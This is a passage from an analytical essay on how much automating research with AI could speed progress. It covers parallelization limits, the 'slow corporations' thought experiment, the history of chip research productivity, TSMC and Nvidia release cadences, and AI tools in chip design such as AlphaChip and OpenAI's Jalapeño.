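Both columns are consistent with the historical record, so it can't settle which is closer to the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. If λ is 0.75, the extra researchers made research 9.5 times as productive, and discoveries must have become 9.5 times harder to make, cancelling out the gain. If λ is 0.3, discoveries became only 2.5 times harder to make.

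β (beta) measures the *fishing-out effect*, the growing difficulty of making discoveries. When the number of researchers grows steadily for a long time, the rate of progress depends only on λ divided by β, so a period of steady growth isn't enough to estimate either one separately. But if a million AI researchers start work next month, the immediate jump in progress depends on λ alone.

Thinking faster avoids much of this problem. Suppose a research question has ten steps, each of which takes a week of thought and depends on the answer to the one before. One researcher finishes in ten weeks. A hundred copies of that researcher can explore a hundred approaches to the first step, which may give a better answer. But they can't begin the second step until they have an answer to the first, so they also need about ten weeks. A single researcher who thinks a hundred times faster finishes in about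 17 hours.

The fast researcher could also try the copies' hundred approaches one after another in the same week, applying the lessons from each to the next, which the copies can't do because they work side by side. This advantage over the copies shrinks when research involves waiting. If every step ends with a two-day experiment, the ordinary researcher takes 90 days and the fast one nearly 21. Thinking a hundred times faster then makes the project a little over four times as fast, because the experiments take 20 days either way.

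### How many researchers can work at once

If λ were a constant 0.75, a million times as many researchers would do a year's research in 17 minutes. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks results like this show that the standard models are missing something. Trammell (2026) summarises his paper on the problem, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

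Trammell points out that repeating the same work produces more goods but not more discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can always make twice as many robots, while two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or machines do them simultaneously, and combine the results.

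He asks readers to imagine a factory trying to make robots more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the factory much faster. Until they have those tools, only a limited number of engineers can be useful.

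Trammell calls whatever raises that ceiling *parallelization technology*. In his model, the amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until it finds a way to use them. He gives Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, as an example.

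The consequences depend on how fast the ceiling rises once AI does all the research. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of effective research inputs, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates explosively but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising indefinitely.

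Nobody knows which of these describes AI research. Trammell believes that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, but that is weak evidence about what happens once researchers are no longer scarce. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of discoveries getting harder.

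His argument that a ceiling exists is convincing. A constant λ is an approximation from modest changes in the number of researchers, and there was never a good reason to extend it to a millionfold increase. He is less convincing about where the ceiling lies. If the first fully automated research groups could already coordinate a million agents, it might not limit them for years.

### Which limits apply to AI workers

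AI workers avoid the limits that come from hiring and training. In the *Notes and References* to his book, Brooks cites one estimate that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year, and another that a long project must expect to lose 20% of its people each year. A company with enough chips could start a thousand copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon, each with the same knowledge as the original, and would lose none of them to resignation.

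Brooks's own example would have ended differently if the two extra programmers had been copies that needed no training. Five workers would have finished the remaining nine person-months in 1.8 months, so the project would have been ready after 3.8 months, slightly ahead of the original deadline. It would still have beaten the deadline if dividing the work five ways had added less than one person-month.

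Communication still takes AI researchers time, though less than it takes humans. Trammell points out that they can share code, records of experiments and machine-readable results directly. But if each of 1,000 agents writes one page a day and reads everyone else's, together they read nearly a million pages a day. Doubling the number of agents would quadruple the reading. Summaries and coordinators can reduce it, as they do in human organisations, but they may leave out details that someone needs.

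AI workers may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so they are likely to favour the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

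Some steps must still happen in order when AI does the work. An AI programmer may fix each fault in seconds, but it still has to fix the first to see the second, and if people review its code, the review takes human time. Experiments in AI research also contain computations that can't begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one sooner. Time compression diseconomies that come from human learning should matter less with AI, but those that come from having to watch a product age should matter just as much.

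### The slow corporations argument

All these limits could leave the impression that even very fast AI researchers would make little difference. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland challenged that view in 2025 with a thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine an AI company with far slower researchers than today's, then to consider what that implies about far faster ones. The numbers in *Slow corporations* are these, where an H100 is a common chip for training AI:

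| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median for a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

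NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI takes over its research. Its 200,000 AI researchers each think 50 times as fast as a person, so they experience one year as 50. About a factor of three in that speed comes from working around the clock. All three companies can do the same total amount of computing.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. The jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argues that AutomatedCorp should discover better algorithms at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times faster. If that is right, he thinks AutomatedCorp would probably make at least three years' worth of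 overall AI progress within one year.

Greenblatt allows generously for crowding. Compared with NormalCorp, SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many, but he treats these as changes of about the same size. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger, so the 50-fold increase in staff counts as only about a threefold increase in output. Most of the predicted speed-up therefore has to come from faster and better researchers, where the argument should be strongest.

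Chan and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. They are probably right, but this does not guarantee that having many more or much faster researchers would speed progress up a lot. Greenblatt illustrates this possibility with a wheat farm, which would grow much less with a hundredth of its water but little more with a hundred times as much, because it would run out of land.

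Amdahl's law shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each research project needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of computing, and each takes half the time at NormalCorp. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time to think but can do just as much computing, so it would achieve about a twenty-fifth as much as NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as long to think but can do no more computing, so it would achieve only about twice as much as NormalCorp. Under these assumptions, one can consistently believe that slowing researchers down would be a disaster even though speeding them up would be only a modest improvement.

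Greenblatt doubts that the amounts are so fixed. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and researchers kept finding ways to use it. He also asks readers to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans. The aliens could wrongly worry that faster researchers would hardly help them, so humans need a specific reason to think their own position is different.

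One reader who commented on the LessWrong version of the essay pointed out that SlowCorp could not complete even a normal training run in a week. Its methods would suit a company without such limits, while one that had always faced them would have developed training runs that finished in a day. SlowCorp would therefore do badly partly because the change was sudden, and that part of the slowdown does not imply a speed-up for AutomatedCorp. The reader had no intuition about a better-adapted SlowCorp because it was too hard to imagine.

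Another reader kept SlowCorp's working hours and total computing nearly the same but spread them over 50 years, with one four-hour session a year. The reader thought this version would probably achieve a lot more, because long computations could finish between sessions. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore differences in how long computations take, but this reader could not. The intuition that SlowCorp would fail may therefore come partly from its slow computers rather than its slow researchers.

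A further objection is that AI researchers learn most from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and thinking faster doesn't give them the computing power to run more of these. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size, though he estimated that this would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms.

The thought experiment is most useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who expects fast AI researchers to change little has to explain why slow human researchers would be so damaging. The time experiments take is an adequate explanation only if they already take up a large share of research time. By Amdahl's formula, researchers who think 50 times as fast can make a company's research 20 times as fast only if no more than about 3% of its time goes to things they can't speed up. Better judgement about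 which experiments to run could raise this limit on the speedup, because avoiding a useless experiment saves all the time it would have taken.

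## Chips since 1970: research productivity and release intervals

Chip companies increased their research effort about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that a given amount of research now produces about an eighteenth of the growth it did in the early 1970s.

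### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a company spent $1 million when a graduate earned $10,000, and $10 million when a graduate earned $100,000, its effort stayed at 100 researchers.

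"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that transistor numbers grew at a constant 35% a year, the rate that produces a doubling every two years (ln(2) ÷ 2 = 0.35), rather than measuring the improvement in chips year by year. Because research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate was held fixed, research productivity fell 18-fold. It fell by 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

If progress in chips slowed instead of growing steadily as assumed, research productivity fell even further than estimated. The choice of companies matters more. When the economists counted each company's research budget in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, productivity fell 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold drop. Counting only Intel's research gave a 347-fold drop, mostly because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

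The 8-fold figure is probably too low. By 2010 only 8% of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor category, and Intel surely spent more than 8% of its research budget on chips. But the 18-fold figure could be too high, because companies also spend research money on making chips use less power or do new kinds of work. If the share spent on those goals grew, research on fitting more transistors onto a chip rose less than 18-fold.

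Bloom and colleagues also count every extra researcher in full, which amounts to a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.75, 18 times as many researchers do only 8.7 times as much useful research. Productivity then fell by a factor of 8.7 rather than 18, which is still a large decline.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in doublings. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as many transistors as the first, with 25 times as many researchers. Research had therefore become far more productive when measured in transistors. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Doublings are still the right unit for comparing cycles, since the gain from each cycle is itself a multiple.

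### Why steady doubling is not a shorter cycle

If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have brought a doubling every six weeks. AI companies now predict this kind of change from years to months, but the chip industry did not get it. Under Moore's Law, each doubling took as long as the last and required more research. Companies often treated the doubling as a target, so they had a reason to spend whatever was needed to keep up.

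Chips would have improved faster if research effort had risen suddenly rather than gradually. If the industry had put its 2014 level of effort into chips from 1971 onwards, then in the economists' model the first doubling of density would have taken about six weeks and the last almost two years. Chips would have reached their 2014 density in about 14 years instead of 43, or in about 18 years with a λ of 0.75. Both figures are too optimistic, because engineers in 1971 had no modern computers to design chips with, and factories take time to build even with a larger research budget. But the calculation shows why the history of chips doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress if AI expands research quickly.

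The fall in productivity also makes chips look like a worse target for research than they were. The fishing-out effect, β, is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, that is 7% ÷ 35%, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. Each doubling made the next only about 15% harder, but chips improved so quickly that research on them still got harder quickly.

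The same numbers give the returns to research effort, *r*. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure *r*, notes that when a technology and the effort behind it both grow exponentially, *r* is the technology's growth rate divided by that of the effort. For chips, *r* is about 5, so raising effort by 1% a year was enough to raise density by 5% a year. For the whole economy it is about 0.3, so chips are an unusually favourable case from which to extrapolate to other technologies.

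### What later studies changed

Economists have since disputed whether ideas in general are getting harder to find, but the result for chips has held up well. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper based on US Census Bureau data, found that the effect of research on productivity in American manufacturing grew from 1976 to 2018. It attributes weak growth in the wider economy to rivals' inventions making each result obsolete sooner. But it accepts that narrow fields do become "fished out", and gives the number of transistors on a processor as its example.

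Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that companies get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to, but grow less than their patents would suggest. Patents are a poor substitute for transistor counts, since a company can file several for one idea. An essay in the magazine Asterisk disputes the general conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, but calls Moore's Law perhaps the most compelling evidence for it. Clancy reviewed the debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found that the two sides largely agree on what the data show.

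They agree less on the cause. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that chips face physical limits and rising costs at the same time, and that the two are hard to separate. Cheap AI engineers would help a great deal if the main problem is that each improvement takes more engineering, but much less if transistors are approaching the smallest size that works.

### Moore's forecasts and Intel's tick-tock

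In April 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doing so until it reached 65,000 in 1975. That year, he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about the end of the decade. Engineers had increased the number of components by making chips larger, making components smaller and finding cleverer ways to fit them together, but Moore thought they had nearly run out of ways to improve the fit.

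A doubling every two years can come from one large release or several small ones, so neither forecast was about how often companies release chips.

In the mid-2000s, Intel tied its releases to the two-year rhythm with a schedule it called *tick-tock*. In a "tick" year, it moved an existing processor design to a new *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology with smaller transistors. In a "tock" year, it kept the node and changed the design. Customers could buy a new processor every year, although a new node came only every two years. Engineers could also find faults more easily because they never changed the design and the manufacturing process at once.

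The time between Intel's nodes then began to grow. Its first 45-nanometre (nm) processors went on sale in November 2007, followed by the first at 32 nm in January 2010, 22 nm in April 2012 and 14 nm in late 2014, at intervals of 26, 27 and about 30 months. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the interval was now closer to two and a half years than two, and delayed the first 10 nm processors to late 2017. Early in 2016, the company replaced tick-tock with a three-step schedule that added a year of "optimization" on the same node.

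Intel missed even that schedule. It shipped a few 10 nm processors in 2018 but did not sell them in volume until 2019, five years after 14 nm. This was the longest delay in its modern history, but Intel's release dates did not reveal it, because the company kept releasing new processors about once a year in the meantime, nearly all on refined versions of the 14 nm process.

### TSMC's nodes from 7 nm to A14

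TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, took the lead from Intel during that delay. It began volume production at 7 nm in April 2018. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* dates the start of 5 nm production to the second quarter of 2020. TSMC held a ceremony for 3 nm in December 2022, and Tom's Hardware reported that 2 nm production began in the last quarter of 2025. The next full node is A14, short for 14 ångströms (1.4 nm), though these names stopped matching any dimension of a transistor long ago.

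The table lists TSMC's nodes and the AI chips that Nvidia has built or announced on each. Logic density is the number of transistors per unit area in circuits that calculate rather than store data. The speed gain is for the same power consumption.

| TSMC node | Volume production | Time since last node | Gain in logic density | Gain in speed | Nvidia's AI chips on this node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
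| 7 nm | April 2018 | – | – | – | A100 (2020) |
| 5 nm | Spring 2020 | 2 years | 1.8 times | 15% | H100 (2022), B200 (2024), B300 (2025) |
| 3 nm | December 2022 | 2.6 years | 1.6 times | 10–15% | Rubin (2026), Rubin Ultra (2027) |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | 2.9 years | Up to 1.2 times | 10–15% | – |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | 2–3 years | 1.23 times | 10–15% | – |

All the gains are TSMC's own figures, and the 2 nm gain is measured against an improved version of 3 nm. They show density growth slowing sharply. The rate of progress, ln(gain) ÷ time, was 0.29 a year for the move to 5 nm, not far below the 0.35 of Moore's Law. It fell to 0.18 for the move to 3 nm and about 0.06 for the move to 2 nm. A14 should raise it slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.10.

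Even these figures overstate the density gain at 3 nm, because chips also need memory cells, which shrank by only about 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production*. Speed has held up better than density. Each node still brings a similar speed gain, but TSMC's customers now wait longer for it. The 2 nm node's gain of 10–15% explains only part of the iPhone 18 Pro processor's 25% improvement. Apple had to get the rest from other sources, for example the design, faster memory or higher power consumption.

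The time between nodes is much shorter than the time needed to make one. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei put the lead time for a node such as A14 at five to seven years, including building the factories and increasing their output, and said "there are no shortcuts." With a lead time of six years and three years between full nodes, TSMC has two full nodes in progress at any time, by Little's law.

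To reach volume production in 2028, TSMC must have started work on A14 between about 2021 and 2023, well before it mass-produced anything at 2 nm. Lessons from 2 nm production can still improve A14's yield, but they come too late to change its basic design. By July 2026, A14 test chips had reached close to 90% of their target performance, and TSMC was planning trial production for 2027. Going from a test chip that nearly meets its targets to mass production would therefore take about two years.

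Customers also take years to move to a new node. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in 3% of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the discs of silicon on which it makes chips. The largest share, 33%, came from the 5 nm node, which was six years old.

### A new node every year

TSMC now plans a new node every year for phones and personal computers, and one every two years for AI and other heavy computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Most of the yearly nodes are refinements of earlier ones. A13, planned for 2029, is A14 with every length reduced by 3%, so the same circuit takes up 6% less area. N2U, a version of the 2 nm node due in 2028, runs 3–4% faster than the previous version or uses 8–10% less power.

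A13 increases density by about 6% in one year, while A14 increases it by 23% over two to three years, or 7–10% a year. The smaller, more frequent release therefore does not bring faster progress, as was also the case with the monthly phones.

The refinements do save customers work, because a company can move a chip from A14 to A13 with little or no redesign, whereas a full node requires new tools and new circuit designs. *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most customers will probably stay with versions of 2 nm, up to N2U, before moving to A14. Wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027, so reusing a design may be worth more to them than a few per cent of speed.

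Even a node's release date depends on whether one counts process readiness, volume production or the first chip to use it. A16 is a version of 2 nm that delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. TSMC first listed it for 2026, then moved it to 2027, explaining that the process would be ready in 2026 but customers would not need volume production until later. IT之家 reported in November that mass production should start around the end of 2026 and that the first A16 chip would appear about a year after that.

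### Nvidia's yearly AI chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, used to release a new generation every two or three years. In May 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had moved to a "one-year rhythm". The speeds below are from Nvidia's specifications, in trillions of operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. They exclude the effect of sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations and doubles the headline figures.

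| Nvidia chip | First shipped | Time since last | 16-bit speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | – | 125 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 3 years | 312 | 2.5 times |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 years | 989 | 3.2 times |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 years | 2,250 | 2.3 times |
| B300 | 2025 | 1 year | 2,250 | None |

The first chip on the yearly schedule was no faster than its predecessor with 16-bit numbers, but it was about 50% faster with 4-bit numbers and had 50% more memory, which lets it run larger models. Nvidia had already made a similar upgrade in 2024 with the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory but the same computing speed. The measured release interval therefore depends on whether the H200 counts as a generation.

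Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, is a better test of the new schedule than the B300, because it moves to 3 nm, while Nvidia designed the B300 as a half-step on the same node. But if Nvidia alternates large steps with small ones, the schedule resembles Intel's tick-tock, and a full-sized gain still takes two years.

### How products come faster than nodes

Nvidia can release chips yearly, even though each takes more than a year to design, because it works on several generations at once. In March 2025, before the B300 had shipped, it published a plan that ran through Rubin and Rubin Ultra to the Feynman generation in 2028. Nvidia can also keep the same process node for several generations. It used versions of TSMC's 5 nm process for three, and will reportedly be the first customer for TSMC's A16 process, with Feynman.

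The B200 is made on the same node as the H100, and most of its speed gain came from using more silicon. A chip-making machine can print only a limited area at once, called the *reticle limit*, and the H100 was already close to it. Nvidia built the B200 from two pieces of about that size, joined so that software treats them as one chip. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, but each piece is only about 14% faster than an H100. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so it is about 1.6 times as fast per watt.

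TSMC (2026) said in April that it was producing packages 5.5 times the reticle limit and planned one 14 times the limit for 2028, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. Package area would grow 2.5-fold in about two years, faster than Moore's Law, without requiring smaller transistors.

Number formats are another source of gains. A program that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 moves half as much data and can do about twice as many calculations per second on the same chip, if the AI model still works well with the rounded numbers. The H100 added 8-bit formats designed for AI, and the B200 added 4-bit ones. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a factor of 16 in what he called a 1,000-fold improvement in the company's AI chips over ten years to number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, and 2 to sparsity. Newer process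 nodes, from 28 nm to 5 nm, contributed only a factor of 2.5.

Nvidia's standard H100 server connects eight chips directly, while a B200 rack connects 72, so more chips can work on one model with less waiting for data. The gain reported for a rack may therefore be much larger than the gain for a single chip, but part of it comes from buying more chips.

These gains lower costs for anyone who runs AI models, whether they come from smaller transistors or from numbers with fewer bits, but they don't show that Nvidia or TSMC now completes a development cycle faster. Even how fast transistor numbers have grown depends on what is considered one chip. Nvidia went from 54 billion transistors in the A100 to 208 billion in the B200, doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law. If each half of the B200 is considered a separate chip, the doubling took more than four years.

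A fairer comparison would hold the number format, silicon area and power consumption fixed, and measure how long each further gain took. By that standard, AI chips have improved much more slowly than their release dates suggest. Progress may also be harder to sustain with current methods. Designers can halve a 4-bit number format only twice, and a package with two and a half times as much silicon needs correspondingly more wafers, from factories that TSMC has to plan years in advance.

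## Using AI to design and manufacture chips

OpenAI took nine months to bring its first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to *tape-out*, when a company sends the finished design to the factory. OpenAI (2026) believes that no one has developed an advanced chip of this kind faster, and credits its own AI models with speeding up parts of the work. But most of the chips will not arrive until the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). How much AI can shorten chip development therefore depends on the work both before and after tape-out.

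### The stages of a chip

Architects first decide on a chip's contents, such as the number of computing units and the amount of memory. Logic designers then describe the circuits in code that specifies how data moves at each tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check that the code does what the architects intended by simulating it and sometimes by proving that certain errors can't occur. Layout engineers turn the code into transistors and wires and decide where each one goes.

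After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils for each layer's pattern, and builds the chip on a wafer layer by layer. Packaging joins the finished silicon to its memory and outside connections. Engineers test the first chips, correct any faults, and order volume production.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* reports that designing a chip takes 18 to 36 months at 5 nm or 3 nm, and 12 to 24 months at older nodes. Sequoia invests in a company that promises faster chip design, so it has a reason to make the usual process sound slow. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months, and reports that AI is cutting this to less than a year.

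Verification takes roughly half of a chip project's time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people by Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software. Most projects were late. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported that 75% were late in the 2024 survey, up from about two-thirds historically.

Even with so much checking, the first version of a chip seldom works well enough to go into production. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster of Siemens EDA reports that only 5% of respondents working on non-reprogrammable chips had a first version ready for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. The historical figure was around 30%, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the comparison with earlier years is less reliable. Many participants worked on AI accelerators and other complex processors,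 so simpler chips may do better. Every failed version means a *respin*, in which the company corrects the design and sends it through the factory again.

### AI agents for logic design and verification

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants had gone beyond pilot projects with AI, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. Teams most often used it to trace the causes of faults, write tests and find what the tests had missed. Siemens counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so presumably fewer teams use language models. First-time success fell while AI was in wide use, but chips also became more complex, so the survey can't show whether AI helped.

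Language-model agents can write and debug a circuit's code much as they do ordinary software, using a simulator to test it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) lists claims from companies that sell these agents. Cadence reports up to ten times the productivity on selected design and verification tasks, and one checking loop that shrank from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports reaching validated code up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. Wang points out that each company chose its own task and baseline, and that none measured the time to deliver a whole chip.

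The startup Architect Labs claimed in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and fully verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, working from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A working FPGA version is good evidence that the logic does something useful, but it can't reveal faults in a final layout or in manufactured silicon.

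*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) reported that a processor called Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple kind of processor. The lead fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. Both figures are from before manufacture.

AI can speed up writing a chip's code without speeding up verification. If an AI system misreads a specification and also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake, and the faulty design will pass. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer every clock cycle or the same average rate under uneven traffic. Even a small change can take a long time to check. Editing one line that controls a widely used signal may alter the timing across much of the chip, and engineers then have to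 repeat earlier checks.

Wang proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change, rather than the time until the code appears. No one has published such a measurement for a complete leading chip.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over chip layouts

Engineers have used AI for layout longer than for most other stages of chip design, and how well it works has been debated for longer too. They begin a layout by placing the largest blocks, mostly memories, because their positions determine how far signals have to travel. Long wires make a chip slower and use more power. In 2020 Google researchers introduced a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns to place these blocks through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program gets a score for each attempt and adjusts itself to score better.

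AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid. A neural network places one large block at a time until none are left, then a conventional program arranges clusters of small circuits around them. Only then does AlphaChip calculate the cost of the layout:

*cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion*

Density measures how tightly the circuits are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. All three measures are scaled so that they can be added into a single score. The network learns to produce layouts with a lower score, which is a quick substitute for measuring the chip's real speed and power consumption. Because the score comes only at the end, the network gets little guidance on which placements were mistakes. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning inefficiently, and favours inferring the score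 from experts' layouts instead.

The Google team reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power consumption, performance and area. Google used ten of AlphaChip's layouts in one generation of its TPU chips for AI, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) challenged the claim that Google's method was an advance on older ones. In the paper's comparisons, a decades-old technique called *simulated annealing* often did better with far less computing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps all those that improve it, along with a shrinking share of those that make it worse. The critics also complained that Google had not released all the code and data needed to reproduce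 its results, and it still had not done so by November 2025.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google that the critics had not tested the published method. The critics had skipped *pre-training*, in which AlphaChip is trained on other blocks before it is given a new one. On one public processor design, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the result it could reach in six hours with pre-training. The critics had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on designs for 45 nm and 12 nm nodes instead of modern ones.

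Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work, starting from the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024. They used about ten times as many programs to collect training data as before, doubled the recommended training and added 7 nm designs. On Google's own public test design, their AlphaChip runs scored 0.761, where lower is better, compared with Google's published 0.787, so they had probably trained it properly. Simulated annealing did slightly better, at 0.750.

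These are their results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot at 7 nm:

| Method | Total wire length | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 8.9 metres | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 metres | 10 hours |
| Human experts | 6.5 metres | Under 12 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 6.1 metres | 39 minutes |

AlphaChip ran about 2.6 times slower on their machines than on the ones Google recommends, which accounts for some of the 58 hours. It did better in other tests, beating annealing on a measure of signal timing in six of nine combinations of design and node, though annealing produced shorter wires in seven.

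In a blind internal comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders can't check these results because the tools' licences forbid publishing the details. The Google team says *Nature* reviewed the paper a second time and found little to correct. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip design company, and Kahng was the senior author of an earlier method that the Google team said AlphaChip beat.

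Google would have little reason to put bad layouts into chips its business depends on, so AlphaChip probably works well on TPU blocks after training on many similar ones. But the public tests don't support the broader claim that reinforcement learning places blocks better than older methods.

Whoever is right, the effect on lead time is unclear. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* says that AlphaChip cut this step from months to hours, while the human experts in Cheng and colleagues' tests needed less than half a day per design. These could both be true, because a real team has to redo the placement whenever the logic changes. Google taped out the three TPU generations at 13-month intervals, even as it used more of AlphaChip's layouts.

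Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate much more of chip design. According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, their pitch is to cut design time from years to weeks. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) announced in January that the company had raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia's venture capital arm.

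In November, Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presented a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. The model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of AI coding agents. The test measures software work, and designing chips in weeks remains a goal.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is better evidence than any of these claims because the chip has been made and the dates of its development are known. OpenAI designed it to run AI models rather than train them. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft already design their own AI chips, and that Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into doing so.

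| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | 0 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| About May 2026 | Testing of the first chips begins | 22 |
| August 2026 | An improved version is in the factory | 25 |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to install the first systems | 29 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned output arrives | 41 |

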